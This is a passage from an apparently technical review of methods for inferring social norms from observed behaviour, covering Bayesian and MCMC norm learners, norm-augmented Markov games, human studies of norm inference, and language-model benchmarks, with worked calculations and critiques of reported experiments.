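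The Bayesian observer also had the advantage of adopting a fixed number of norms. It ranked the candidates and adopted the top 18, even if some were less likely than there being no norm. Cranefield and colleagues call this a conservative strategy, because the observer may avoid things that are allowed. But it also limits how strict the observer can become, and the rivals had no such limit. It would have been easy to rank plan recognition's candidates by their ratios and keep the top 18 too. Because the number was fixed, the Bayesian observer also never had to decide in the test whether a norm exists, which is what the odds are for.

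Plan recognition, by contrast, had to make that decision with a threshold of 0.5. That is a low bar for a prohibition, since three equally popular routes would all exceed it even without a norm. Cranefield and colleagues don't report results for any other threshold, so it's impossible to tell how much of the failure this choice caused.

### Whether the travelers had a choice of routes

*Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) raises a more basic doubt about the 2016 experiments by describing their graph as "actually a tree". A tree has only one path between any two points, unless the traveler doubles back. If each goal was a journey between two given places, as the 2016 paper assumes, each goal would have had only one sensible route.

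Plan recognition would then have had no alternative plans to compare. It could not have detected that travelers were avoiding a route, because each journey had only one possible route. It also could not have found evidence against an obligation, since that evidence would have to come from alternative plans. The threshold of 0.5 would have made no difference, and the test would have revealed almost nothing about the method's central idea.

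The Bayesian method would also have lost much of its evidence if each goal had only one route. Seeing a traveler take a route that complied with a candidate norm would not have changed the norm's odds. If the route broke the norm, the odds would have fallen to a hundredth of their previous value, assuming a compliance rate of 0.99. Observed routes could therefore have ruled out candidate norms, but only sanctions could have raised a norm's odds.

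The results fit this picture fairly well. When 1 percent of runs ignored the norms, there were few genuine sanctions to learn from. Between the first run and the twentieth, recall rose from 43 to 96 percent, but precision rose only from 63 to 65 percent. The observer learned what was allowed but not what was forbidden. When 30 percent of runs ignored the norms, sanctions were more common, and precision rose from 40 to 67 percent.

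This isn't proof, because precision after one run varied widely between repetitions and neither paper reports how many routes each goal had. The descriptions of the graph are also hard to reconcile. The 2021 paper reports 1,932 candidate norms, and Cranefield and colleagues say they considered every norm their language could express. But with 35 places, there would be 2,450 norms about single places and ordered pairs of places alone. Either the graph was smaller or they left some norms out. Their code is public, so other researchers could check the number of routes and repeat the comparison on a graph that offers a real choice of routes.

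### Testing since then

The 2026 review by Alcaraz and colleagues shows how little testing there has been in the field as a whole. Of the 35 studies they selected from 2009 to 2024, six have no experimental results, 13 use toy examples, and 16 use something more sophisticated. By toy examples they mean small environments with few possible states and actions and no real-world data. The review excludes theses, so these figures don't include Lazzarin's experiment.

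Alcaraz and colleagues find that most evaluations rely on simulations, such as agents using an elevator, and question whether the results would carry over to large and changing systems. Real data are more common in work that extracts norms from text. One tool finds norms in the bug reports of open source software projects with a precision of 73 percent and a recall of 74 percent. Those figures measure how well it classifies written norms, so they aren't comparable with the behavioral measures of 2016. Text is easier to test on because a person can read a contract or a bug report and check whether the norm is there. For unwritten norms, researchers have a known answer to check against only if they create the society themselves.

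Alcaraz and colleagues call for public test environments and standard measures so that researchers can compare methods under the same conditions. Progress may be slow, since they found only one or two new papers a year after 2018. Murali and colleagues took the Bayesian method beyond simulations by studying relations between governments, but they didn't use a plan library, so their study does not show whether comparing plans helps an observer learn the norms of a real society.

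## 2021: searching an unlimited language of norms

The Bayesian observer of 2016 needs a complete list of candidate norms before it starts. The graph in the 2016 experiments yielded 1,932 of them, few enough for a computer to score one by one. A slightly richer language makes the list impossible to complete, because a norm such as "don't visit C after B" can be extended to "don't visit C after B and then E", and so on without limit. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, Cranefield and Dhiman replaced the list with a grammar that can generate norms of any length and a random search through them.

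### A grammar for norms

The grammar of tasks and actions described earlier generates plans, while this one generates norms. It is a probabilistic context-free grammar, which means that each rule has a probability. A small one for the travel example could look like this, with a vertical bar between the options:

- NORM → no norm (0.5) | never visit PLACE, CONDITION (0.5)
- CONDITION → always (0.8) | after visiting PLACE, CONDITION (0.2)
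- PLACE → A | B | C | D | E (0.2 each)

To generate a norm, a program starts with NORM and picks options at random, with these probabilities, until no symbols in capitals remain. A norm's prior probability is the product of the probabilities of the options that produce it. For "never visit C", this is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.08. For "never visit C after visiting A", it is 0.0032, 25 times lower. Norms can be any length, but every further condition divides the prior by 25 again, so long norms start out very improbable.

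The observer now prefers shorter norms, so it chooses a ban on C over a ban on C after A, which the 2016 method left tied. But this preference isn't evidence, and here it makes the observer too strict, since the true norm forbids C only on the way from A to D.

The prior also makes the observer slower to accept any norm. If 30 percent of travelers ignore the norms, the ten routes favor a ban on C over having no norm by 4.5 to 1. The prior favors having no norm by 6.25 to 1, so that remains slightly more probable. After 20 routes in the same proportions, the evidence favors the ban by 20 to 1, and the ban becomes more probable.

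### How the search works

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) methods take a random walk through a set of possibilities, following rules that make the walk spend time at each one in proportion to its posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data. Cranefield and Dhiman used a standard version, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which they adapted from 2019 work by Saad and colleagues on generating computer programs that model data. *A Concept Learning Approach to Multisensory Object Perception* (2014) had already used the same basic step to find descriptions of objects perceived through several senses, and credits it to Goodman and colleagues in 2008.

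For norms, the search goes like this:

1. Generate a starting norm at random from the grammar.
2. Pick one of the grammar symbols behind the current norm, each with equal probability.
3. Delete everything that came from that symbol and generate a replacement from the same symbol.
4. Calculate an acceptance ratio, r, for the new norm.
5. Move to the new norm with probability r, or with certainty if r is 1 or more. Otherwise stay at the old norm and count it again.
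6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 thousands of times, discard the early part of the walk, and count how often each norm occurs in the rest.

With these steps, the acceptance ratio simplifies to:

r = (likelihood of the runs under the new norm / likelihood under the old norm) × (size of the old norm / size of the new norm)

The size of a norm is the number of symbols that step 2 could pick.

Suppose the current norm is "never visit B", and the search replaces B with C. If 30 percent of travelers ignore the norms, the ten runs are about 410 times as likely under the ban on C as under the ban on B, so the search accepts the change. It would accept the opposite change about one time in 410. Occasionally accepting a worse norm lets the search leave a norm that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall.

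The prior doesn't appear in the formula because it already affects which norms the search proposes. "Never visit C" and "never visit C after visiting A" explain the runs equally well, and their sizes are 3 and 5, so the search accepts a move from the shorter to the longer with probability 0.6. But step 3 generates the longer norm much less often than the shorter one. Together, the proposal and acceptance probabilities make the search spend 25 times as many steps at the shorter norm, which is the ratio of their priors.

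### Norms that don't affect the task

A grammar can generate many norms that have nothing to do with what the observer is watching. Suppose the map also has 20 villages that lie on no route from A to D. A ban on any one of them would have the same prior as the ban on C, and no traveler would ever break it. The ten runs are 4.5 times as likely under the ban on C as under any one village ban, but the 20 village bans together would still take up more than four times as many steps of the search as the ban on C.

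Cranefield and Dhiman therefore added a penalty for norms that are irrelevant to the task. They consider a norm relevant only if it makes the observed runs more likely than they would be with no norm. They multiply the prior of an irrelevant norm by a number between 0 and 1 (0.1 in their experiment). In the search, this makes a move from a relevant norm to an irrelevant one ten times less acceptable, and the reverse move ten times more acceptable. With this penalty, the ban on C would take up more than twice as many steps as all the village bans combined.

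The penalty suits an observer that wants to perform the task it has been watching. It doesn't show that the village bans are false. If the observer later needs to travel to one of the villages, it will have to start learning again.

### The block-moving robot

To test the method, Cranefield and Dhiman simulated a robot arm that clears blocks from part of a table. The table has three zones. Each block is red, blue or green, and square, circular or triangular. The robot has to move five blocks, in any order, and can put each one in any zone, though a norm may restrict where they go.

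The grammar gives "no norm" a prior of 0.5. It also generates prohibitions and obligations, each of which can have a permission as an exception. An obligation can depend on any number of earlier moves. The language has 2,304 possible obligations that depend on one earlier move, 110,592 that depend on two, and more than five million that depend on three. General terms such as "any color" have a higher prior than specific ones.

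The true norm was an obligation with an exception. After putting a red block in zone 1, the robot had to put the next block in zone 2, but it was allowed to put square blocks in zone 3. This norm refers to only one earlier move, so the experiment didn't test the method on long norms. There are roughly 150,000 ways to combine an obligation of this length with an exception, few enough for a computer to list them all.

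The observer calculates the likelihood one block at a time. If a norm permits two zones for a block, each has a probability of 1/2. With no norm, each of the three zones has a probability of 1/3. Suppose the robot puts a red block in zone 1 and then a triangular one in zone 2, as the norm requires. A robot that follows the norm is three times as likely to make that second move as one that chooses freely. If 30 percent of runs ignore the norm, the run is 2.4 times as likely under the true norm as under no norm, and a run that breaks the norm is 0.3 times as likely. If the robot never places another block after putting a red one in zone 1, the norm never applies and the run doesn't affect the comparison.

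The 2016 model is slightly different because its agent chooses among complete plans. Suppose there are two blocks, a red one followed by a triangular one. Seven complete plans obey the norm, and only one begins with the red block going to zone 1. Under the 2016 model, a compliant robot would therefore start that way one time in seven, compared with one time in three under the 2021 model. Calculating block by block is simpler and doesn't require a list of plans, but it assumes the robot doesn't look ahead to avoid restricting its next move.

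Cranefield and Dhiman varied the share of runs in which the robot ignored the norm, from 0 to 0.55 in steps of 0.05. At each value they ran three trials, each with ten separate random walks, or chains, of 4,800 steps.

They scored the observer on the norm that occurred most often in its chains, using the behavioral measures from 2016. Precision ranged from 0.77 to 0.98 and recall from 0.88 to 0.98. Neither fell steadily as violations increased. Precision was lowest at a violation rate of 0.35 and recovered to 0.88 at 0.5. With only three trials per rate, much of this variation is probably chance.

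The highest scores may be as high as the correct norm would get. To estimate precision and recall, Cranefield and Dhiman generated 100,000 random runs under the true norm and treated them as the full set of permitted runs. Five blocks with three zones allow 29,160 different runs, and a random sample of 100,000 can miss up to about 3 percent of the permitted ones. Even an observer with the right norm could therefore score about 0.97.

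The lower scores are harder to interpret, because the paper gives no score for an observer with no norms. The norm applies only when a red block goes to zone 1 and another block follows it. A robot that chooses zones at random will obey the norm at least 82 percent of the time if one of the five blocks is red, and at least 68 percent of the time if two are. So a precision of 0.77 might be no better than ignoring the norm. The code and data are public in DagsHub's *MCMC norm learning* repository, so other researchers could calculate this baseline.

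### Chains that did not settle

The observer can also choose the visited norm with the highest posterior score, which is the prior times the likelihood. Cranefield and Dhiman conclude that the true norm or an equivalent one scored highest as long as the robot ignored the norm in no more than 25 percent of runs, but they also report that the true norm sometimes lost at 25 percent. Whenever it lost, "no norm" scored highest. The search may not be at fault, because if the robot often ignores the norm, the runs may not provide enough evidence to overcome the high prior of "no norm", and the observer would need to see more runs.

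The two ways of choosing should agree if the chains are long enough. To check this, Cranefield and Dhiman used R-hat, a standard statistic that compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. If all the chains have settled into the same distribution, R-hat is close to 1. Calculating R-hat requires a distance between norms, so they measured how many parts two norms have in common. They also started the chains at norms that were far apart, so it would be easier to notice if the chains stayed apart.

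R-hat rose from 1.05 for segments of 50 steps to 1.24 for segments of 1,200, when it should have fallen toward 1 as the chains got longer. The chains had not settled, so the share of steps spent at a norm isn't a reliable estimate of its probability. For example, the ban on C could appear in 60 percent of an observer's steps without being 60 percent likely.

Cranefield and Dhiman argue that this matters less if the observer only wants the best norm. A norm's posterior score doesn't depend on how often the search visits it, so one chain only has to reach the right norm once. This defense is reasonable, but an observer who keeps only the best norm loses much of the benefit of a Bayesian method. A newcomer deciding whether to risk a punishment needs to know how confident to be in that norm, and whether several others are nearly as likely.

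### The travel task again

Cranefield and Dhiman also ran the search on the 2016 travel task. When 1 percent of runs ignored the norms, precision was 68 percent and recall 90 percent, compared with 65 and 96 percent for the original Bayesian method. When 30 percent of runs ignored them, the search was about 7 percent worse on precision and 5 percent worse on recall. It still performed far better than data mining and the 2013 plan recognition algorithm.

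The random search had little room to improve on the original method in this task, because the original scores every candidate exactly and the search can only approximate that. The rerun mainly shows that the approximation works nearly as well. As in 2016, the tree-shaped graph makes this a weak test of learning from routes. The paper doesn't specify whether the observer also used sanctions in the rerun.

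### What the observer still has to know

In the robot experiment, the observer used no sanctions. It learned from where the robot put the blocks, so it treated an unpunished violation as one of the runs that ignore the norm. This makes the method suitable for societies where nobody punishes anyone, but instead of sanctions the observer needs to know the robot's task and which moves are possible, and to see every move. It also assumes that all possible moves are equally attractive, so it could mistake a zone that is hard to reach for a forbidden one.

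The observer also knew the exact rate at which the robot ignored the norm. Cranefield and Dhiman say that an observer could estimate this rate, but they didn't test what happens if the estimate is wrong. Norms in the language can be any length, but the vocabulary is fixed. The grammar covers only colors, shapes, zones and the order of moves, so the observer could never learn a rule about heavy blocks or what to do when a person is nearby. Cranefield and Dhiman chose the true norm from the same grammar, which guaranteed that the search could find it.

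### Language models in place of the grammar

Some later work also treats a pattern of behavior as a small program, but uses a language model to propose the programs. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) introduces a method called ROTE, in which a language model writes several Python programs that might explain what an agent has done. ROTE weights each program by its prior probability and by how well it predicts the agent's past actions, then combines the best ones to predict the next action. Because a language model can write a rule about almost anything, ROTE doesn't need a fixed vocabulary. But a program that predicts an agent's actions well could describe a habit, a preference or a norm.

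Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, applied a similar idea to people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose spots in a virtual parking lot. They got a discount for choosing different spots of the same color and paid a high price for choosing the same spot. A language model read each pair's messages and early choices and wrote five programs that might describe their agreement. The best programs matched 66 percent of the pair's later choices on average, compared with 56 percent for programs that trained people wrote for some of the pairs and 4.5 percent for random choice. The model had an advantage over a newcomer who only watches, because it could read the messages.

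In a larger experiment with 674 pairs, Yu and Thompson taught participants complex norms, such as taking turns at the cheapest spot of a matching color. Partners who had learned different norms and couldn't discuss them sometimes switched to simpler rules, for example by no longer taking turns. When partners could talk halfway through, they mostly kept the complex norms. An observer who strongly favors short norms might therefore do well in a society whose members can't negotiate, but be misled in one where they can.

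Li and colleagues went further and let language models describe norms in ordinary sentences. In NormGym, a model spends 200 steps in a simulated place such as a café, and after each step it updates its written guess about the hidden norm. It then has to complete tasks without breaking the norm. The norms are arbitrary so that a model can't rely on customs it already knows. The best of seven models completed the task without a violation in 55.3 percent of tests. The models could sometimes correct themselves after being sanctioned, but they learned little from watching how others behaved, the only evidence available to Cranefield and Dhiman's observer in the robot experiment.

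## 2019 to 2024: agents with different goals and shared norms

Every traveler in the running example wants to get from A to D. In most societies, agents want different things, so an observer has to work out how much of their behavior comes from their own goals and how much from rules they all follow. Tan Zhi-Xuan cowrote two papers on this problem. In 2019, Tan and Ong tested whether people separate norms from desires when they watch others. In 2024, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built simulated agents that make this distinction.

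### Three assumptions about what agents share

Plan-based methods assume that the observer knows each agent's goal, that all agents choose from the same plans, and that all agents follow the same norms. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the observer sees a traveler avoid C and concludes that C is forbidden. The observer may be wrong about the goal, because the traveler was never going to D, or about the available plans, because the traveler's truck is too wide for the road to C. The observer may also be right that a norm exists but wrong about whom it covers, because C is closed to visitors and open to residents.

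None of these assumptions requires agents to want the same thing. An observer can know that one traveler is going to D and another to E. People don't seem to assume that others share their goals either. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) analyzed the choices of 206 people in a treasure hunt. On each step, a participant could move or, for a smaller penalty, watch another player who might be after a different chest. A model that inferred the other player's goal predicted how long people watched, with a correlation of 0.83, while a model that assumed both players wanted the same chest fit poorly.

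### Why different goals help

Nine of the ten travelers avoid C. If all nine are truck drivers, a single fact could explain this without a norm: truck drivers dislike C, perhaps because its streets are narrow. If three are truck drivers, three are cyclists and three are tourists, explaining it without a norm takes three separate facts, one for each group.

This estimate leaves out the tenth traveler and assumes that each group has a one in five chance of disliking C so much that its members never take it. Members of the other groups choose among the three routes at random. If all nine travelers belong to one group, the probability that they all avoid C without a norm is 0.2 + 0.8 × (2/3)⁹, or about 22 percent. With three groups of three, it is (0.2 + 0.8 × (2/3)³)³, or about 8 percent. If everyone obeyed a norm against C, all nine would be certain to avoid it, so the evidence favors the norm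 by 4.5 to 1 with one group and 12 to 1 with three.

More runs can't make up for a lack of variety in the groups observed. However many truck drivers avoid C, the evidence for a norm never exceeds 5 to 1, because there is still a one in five chance that truck drivers dislike C. With three groups, the limit is 125 to 1.

This calculation assumes that the groups' reasons are unrelated. Potholes in C would put off all three groups, so the observer could still confuse an undesirable route with a forbidden one. But the observer can learn something from how much each traveler stands to gain. If going through C would save some travelers two hours and they still avoid it, potholes are a poor explanation unless those travelers would rather lose two hours than put up with them.

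Researchers in robotics use the same idea to learn safety rules from demonstrations. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) posed the problem of finding a rule that holds across tasks, as when a self-driving car must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. Kim, Swamy and colleagues tested a solution on a simulated robot in a maze in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023). The robot could walk through the walls, but a rule penalized this. The learner had no access to the rule, so it used demonstrations from an expert that followed it, and searched for a rule that would explain why the expert passed up more rewarding routes.

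The learner inferred nonexistent walls from a single task, and these would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. It mistook actions the expert had no reason to take for forbidden ones. It approximately recovered the maze when it learned from all ten tasks together. Learning from each task separately and then combining the results did not work.

To be certain of the whole rule, a learner would need far more than ten tasks. Kim and colleagues show that it would need as many different expert behaviors as there are combinations of state and action, and that the rule must have constrained the expert in every one. They consider such certainty unnecessary, because a learner that has seen enough tasks can behave safely on average in new tasks of the same kind. Their learner knows the reward in each task and assumes that the rule never changes, so the experiment relies on the first and third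 assumptions without testing them.

### How people separate norms from desires

Tan and Ong propose that people think of norms as constraints that different agents share, and of desires as belonging to each agent separately. Their model has two people. The actor can comply with a possible norm or not, and the judge, who sees the actor fail to comply, can object or stay silent. Each has a separate desire, but the same norm influences both. The observer's belief in the norm is then:

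P(norm | both actions) ∝ P(norm) × P(actor's action | norm) × P(judge's response | norm)

The observer calculates each of the last two terms by averaging over whether that person wants the outcome. A judge may object to litter just because they like clean streets, so the objection is weaker evidence of a norm if most people like clean streets.

The researchers recruited 200 Americans, who read two short stories. In one, a diner leaves a tray on the table instead of returning it, and another diner may object. The other is the littering story described earlier. Some participants supplied the numbers that the model needs, such as how likely someone is to return a tray without wanting to if a norm requires it. About 50 others per story judged how likely the norm and the desires were after each action, and Tan and Ong compared their average judgments with the model's. They tried three versions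 of the model:

| What the version assumes | Correlation, trays | Correlation, litter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms affect actions directly and also change desires | 0.944 | 0.934 | 0.939 |
| Norms affect actions directly but not desires | 0.974 | 0.887 | 0.931 |
| Norms affect actions only by changing desires | 0.981 | 0.828 | 0.905 |

Tan and Ong favor the first version. Participants' direct answers support it, since they thought that a norm changes both what people want and what people do when their desires stay the same. The correlations are less decisive. The first version came last of the three in the tray story, its average lead is tiny, and each correlation appears to rest on only eight average judgments. Many participants were also already sure that the norms existed before they read what anyone did. The results show that people combine evidence from an actor and a judge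 much as the model predicts. But each story has only two people, so the results don't show how people infer a norm from many agents with different goals.

Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian perspective on observers' inference of group norms*, used larger groups and an unfamiliar norm. Participants watched animated characters, some of whom moved in straight lines, and estimated how likely it was that the group had a norm of doing so. In the third experiment, with 32 participants, the average estimate rose from 0.32 when a quarter of the characters moved in straight lines to 0.85 when they all did. Estimates of whether the characters wanted to move that way rose less, from 0.55 to 0.74. The model that fit best treated the two inferences as independent, which conflicts with the version that Tan and Ong favor.

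Duan and colleagues also argue that people do more than track frequencies, because a model that did only that predicted the judgments less well. This evidence is weak, because in the strictest comparisons the 95 percent interval for the Bayesian model's effect also included zero.

### Norm-augmented Markov games

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan start from the Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act step by step in a shared environment. Each action changes the environment's state with some probability, and each agent has its own rewards. A norm-augmented Markov game adds a list of candidate norms. Each agent keeps a belief about which of these norms the others follow, and subtracts the expected penalty for breaking norms from its own reward. For example, if an agent is 50 percent sure that the others follow a ban, and the penalty for breaking it is 1, the agent subtracts 0.5 from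 its reward for breaking it.

A prohibition consists of an action and a result that the action must not have. For instance, an agent must not move to a square that holds an apple and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation consists of a trigger, a result and a deadline. For example, when pollution covers more than 30 percent of the river, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The deadline improves on the "eventually" obligations of 2016, which an agent could break only at the end of its path, because an observer can detect a violation as soon as time runs out.

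The agents normally plan for the most reward, counting each breach of a prohibition as a loss. When something triggers an obligation, they plan how to fulfill it, then return to their own interests. Weighing every possible set of norms would take too long, so an agent uses one of two shortcuts. It either obeys each norm it considers at least 95 percent likely, or draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, and draws again.

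An observer uses the same planner to interpret what others do. It assumes that they all know the norms and updates its belief in a set of norms N like this:

P(N | h, s, a) = π(a | h, s, N) × P(N | h) / P(a | h, s)

Here h is the history so far, s is the current state, and a stands for the other agents' latest actions. The term π is the probability of those actions if everyone followed N. Compliance therefore raises the belief in N, and violations lower it.

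The observer can't apply this formula directly, because the 68 candidate norms in the experiments form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use a mean-field approximation, which keeps a separate probability for each norm ν and treats the probability of a set as a product of these:

P(ν | h, s, a) ∝ π(a | h, s, ν) × P(ν | h)

The observer now needs only the probability of the actions if ν were the only norm. It runs the planner to estimate Q, the long-term value of each available action under ν, and assumes that agents choose an action with probability proportional to e^Q, so better actions are more likely but worse ones are still possible. The drawback of the approximation is that it produces the overlapping rules described earlier.

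In the travel example, suppose the three routes are equally good and that breaking the ban on C carries a penalty of 1, as in the experiments. Under the ban, the probability of going through C falls from 33 percent to e⁻¹ / (2 + e⁻¹), or about 16 percent. Each run that avoids C multiplies the odds of a ban by 1.27, and each run through C multiplies them by 0.47. The ten runs favor the ban by 3.9 to 1, close to the 4.5 to 1 that the 2016 method gives for the routes alone at a compliance rate of 0.7. The simulated agents start by giving each norm a probability of 5 percent. An observer that started there would reach about 17 percent after the ten runs, and would need between 40 and 50 runs in the same proportions to reach 95 percent.

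The method differs more from its predecessor when some routes are better than others. If going through C were worth 2 more than the other routes to some travelers, each of them who avoided C would multiply the odds of a ban by 2.0, and each who went there would multiply the odds by 0.73. Avoiding a tempting route is strong evidence of a norm, while taking it is only weak evidence against one. The 2016 method assumes a fixed compliance rate, so a visit to C counts equally against the norm however tempting C is. To account for temptation, the observer must know what C is worth to each traveler.

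### Apples, a river and a newcomer

In the simulated world of apples and a river described earlier, apples grow back more slowly when few are left nearby and when the river is dirty. Agents have their own territories and look like cleaners, farmers or "egalitarians". Three experienced agents followed two prohibitions and three obligations, and a fourth agent had 300 steps to learn these norms by watching them. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan repeated each experiment 13 times.

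The newcomer learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. The exception was an obligation for farmers to pay cleaners in apples. The newcomer's average belief in that norm was only 0.4 at the end. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them, and the newcomer often took the farmers' difficulty in complying as a sign that there was no norm.

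The newcomer also accepted many norms that did not exist. Precision in this table is the share of accepted norms that were real, and recall is the share of the five real norms that the newcomer accepted, so the figures aren't comparable with the behavioral measures of 2016:

| Steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 47% | 25% |
| 150 | 43% | 57% |
| 225 | 34% | 79% |
| 300 | 32% | 83% |

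Going by these averages, the newcomer had found about four real norms and nine false ones by the end. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, precision fell to 6 percent. The newcomer found more real norms the longer it watched, but it picked up false ones even faster.

No agent punishes another in these experiments, and the newcomer doesn't learn from sanctions, so an unpunished violation has the same effect as any other. Agents comply only because Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan gave them an internal penalty for breaking norms they believe in. The researchers suggest that later work add sanctions, both as evidence that a norm exists and as a motive for agents who don't care about norms for their own sake.

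The experiments also don't test whether different goals make norms easier to learn. The framework lets each agent have its own rewards, but in these experiments every agent gets 1 point for each apple and loses 0.01 points for each action. The agents differ in role and territory, but they all want apples.

### Passing norms on and agreeing on new ones

A second experiment started with six agents, two in each role, and three of them knew the norms. Each agent died after a fixed number of steps, and a newcomer with weak beliefs took over its role. A prohibition on picking apples where few were left survived these replacements even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations disappeared even when agents lived for 600 steps.

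Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give two likely reasons. First, a new cleaner has only one other cleaner to learn from, while everyone can demonstrate a prohibition that applies to all. Second, the agents in this experiment drew a new set of norms every 10 steps. An agent on its way to clean the river went back to picking apples if the new set did not include that duty, so anyone watching saw one fewer example of the norm.

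In a third experiment, three agents had no established norms to learn. They tried out norms at random and watched each other do the same. Over 300 steps they came to agree on some norms, although nobody had taught or enforced them. In the reported settings, every agent started with the same 5 percent belief in each norm, although the abstract describes convergence from diverging beliefs. The agents therefore had no conflicting convictions to give up, which made agreement easier. The published curves cover only norms in which belief had reached 95 percent by the end, so they show how agreement develops but not how often it does.

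Different groups of agents agreed on different norms. The most common ones seem to have emerged in eight of the 13 runs, if the "0.61%" in the appendix is a misprint for 61 percent. They included a ban on moving when the river is more than 55 percent dirty, which serves no obvious purpose. Because these agents learn norms from each other, an agent's mistaken inference can help create the norm it inferred. If one agent mistakes another's experiment for a norm and complies, a third then sees two agents complying.

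### Norms that bind only some agents

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan write roles into the norms themselves. All agents can believe that cleaners must clean the river, although the norm binds only cleaners. This preserves the assumption of shared norms, but it gives the observer more candidate norms and less evidence about each. With three roles, 12 possible obligations become 36. The observer must also know which roles exist and be able to see which agent has which role.

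An observer that doesn't know about the groups can go wrong in either direction. Suppose C is closed to visitors but open to residents, and the observer sees six travelers of each kind. No visitor goes through C, but two residents do. Using the 2016 likelihoods for routes, without sanctions or prior odds, the evidence for a ban on C is:

| Runs that the observer counts | Compliance rate 0.99 | Compliance rate 0.7 |
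|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 0.006 | 1.8 |
| Visitors only | 11 | 6.1 |
| Residents only | 0.0005 | 0.3 |

If an observer counts everyone together and expects near-perfect compliance, it concludes that there is no ban, and will break the ban if it is a visitor. If it expects more violations, it leans toward a ban for everyone, and will avoid C unnecessarily if it is a resident. Counting residents and visitors separately gives the right answer for both.

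Observers can also use the size of a group to judge whether a rule binds everyone or only that group. If a rule binds everyone and they see a random sample of violations, the offenders should come from all groups. If four offenders in a row belong to a group that makes up 20 percent of the population, the chance of this under a universal rule is 0.2⁴. This favors a rule for that group alone by 625 to 1. If the group makes up 80 percent, the ratio is only 2.4 to 1.

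Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested this with 480 adults, who saw four members of an invented group break an unstated rule about clothing. When the group made up 20 percent of the population, 54 percent of the usable answers applied the rule to that group alone. When it made up 80 percent, the share fell to 43 percent. Judgments shifted in the right direction, but much less than the ratios would justify. The study also found that people tend to favor rules that cover everyone. The participants had better evidence than most newcomers, because the experimenters pointed out each violation.

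Language models sometimes make the opposite mistake and infer group rules that don't exist. Each agent in NormGym wears one of three shirt colors, and some hidden norms depend on shirt color. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly inferred that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Li and colleagues counted 173 such moves by other agents, all unpunished, before the model dropped the rule, which it did only after receiving a penalty itself. A Bayesian observer using Cranefield and colleagues' sanctioning values would have divided the odds of the rule by about 50 after each of those moves.

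It is harder to tell how well models learn group norms that do exist, because Li and colleagues combine the results for them with results for other norms about sharing resources, such as limits on how many agents may use a place. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed its task without a violation in 30 percent of tests with these norms, compared with 55 percent of tests overall, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better in these tests than overall.

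Some rules depend on the relationship between two people, which a shirt color can't show. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of two people eating from the same dish, which is ordinary for close friends and awkward for coworkers. Their model adds a cost of discomfort to the physical effort of an action:

discomfort = risk × (1 − intimacy)^γ

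Risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, intimacy runs from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly discomfort fades as intimacy grows. In six experiments with 1,554 participants, the model captured how people infer desires and relationships from such actions. Everyone in the model shares the same understanding of what intimacy permits, so the norm is still shared, but an observer can't directly see how intimate two people are. If they share a burrito, the observer has to decide whether they are close friends or coworkers breaking a rule.

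Norms can also vary by place and change over time. *Reading the Room* (2026) criticizes methods that treat them as stable features of an environment. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, children quickly picked up how generously people behaved in a new setting and followed that example only there.

A newcomer that doesn't know how far a norm extends could choose to learn only from agents like itself. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* presents a model in which this is beneficial in diverse populations, even when visible markers are an imperfect guide to who is similar. A visitor that watched only other visitors would correctly learn to avoid C, but it would lose the variety that helps distinguish a norm from a dislike. If all the visitors drove trucks, and truck drivers had a one in five chance of disliking C, the evidence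 for a ban on visitors could never exceed 5 to 1.

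## Up to 2026: planners in place of plan libraries

In the 2013 and 2016 methods, the observer needs a plan library to know that travelers who avoid C could have gone there. A library works for three routes, but the number of plans grows so fast with their length that the observer soon can't go through them all. Since 2009, goal recognition researchers have increasingly replaced the library with a planner, a program that generates plans as needed.

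### How fast a library grows

If an agent has *b* choices at each step, there are about *b*ˡ plans of *l* steps. A driver on Lazzarin's road network has about 2.2 choices at each place, so from any starting point there are about 2,500 journeys of ten moves and six million of twenty. Lazzarin gives a much looser upper limit, 16ˡ, which allows for a road from each of the 16 places to every other. For ten moves, that limit is about a trillion.

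A task network stores plans compactly instead of listing each one. If a task has ten subtasks and an agent can do each in two ways, 20 methods for the subtasks yield 1,024 plans, or about 3.7 billion if the subtasks can come in any order. Compact storage doesn't help much, because Oren and Meneguzzi's algorithms go through every alternative plan after each run.

Lazzarin's workaround was to build only the part of the library needed for an observation. The observer starts with a tree of the places a driver could reach in three moves, and adds three more levels once the driver has made three moves. It then drops the branches that don't fit what it has seen. In one example, a driver starts at place 0, and the observer sees the driver at 5 after two moves and at 4 after four. Two branches reach 4 on the fourth move, one through 1, 5 and 9 and the other through 1, 2 and 3. The observer keeps the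 first because only that branch passes through 5.

This tree is far smaller than the full library, but it still grows exponentially with the length of the journey. It also helps only to recognize the plan the driver used. For the plans the driver didn't use, Lazzarin already relied on a planner, which found one shortest route to the same destination.

It may not be enough for the planner to return one route. In the travel example, three routes are equally short. If the planner always picks the one through B, the observer never considers C, however many travelers avoid it. If the planner breaks ties at random, the chance that C has not come up after ten runs is less than 2 percent. A missing plan also harms the Bayesian method. An observer that knows only the routes through B and E gives a run through B a probability of 1/2 whether or not C is forbidden, so the run provides no evidence about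 C.

### Recognizing a goal by comparing costs

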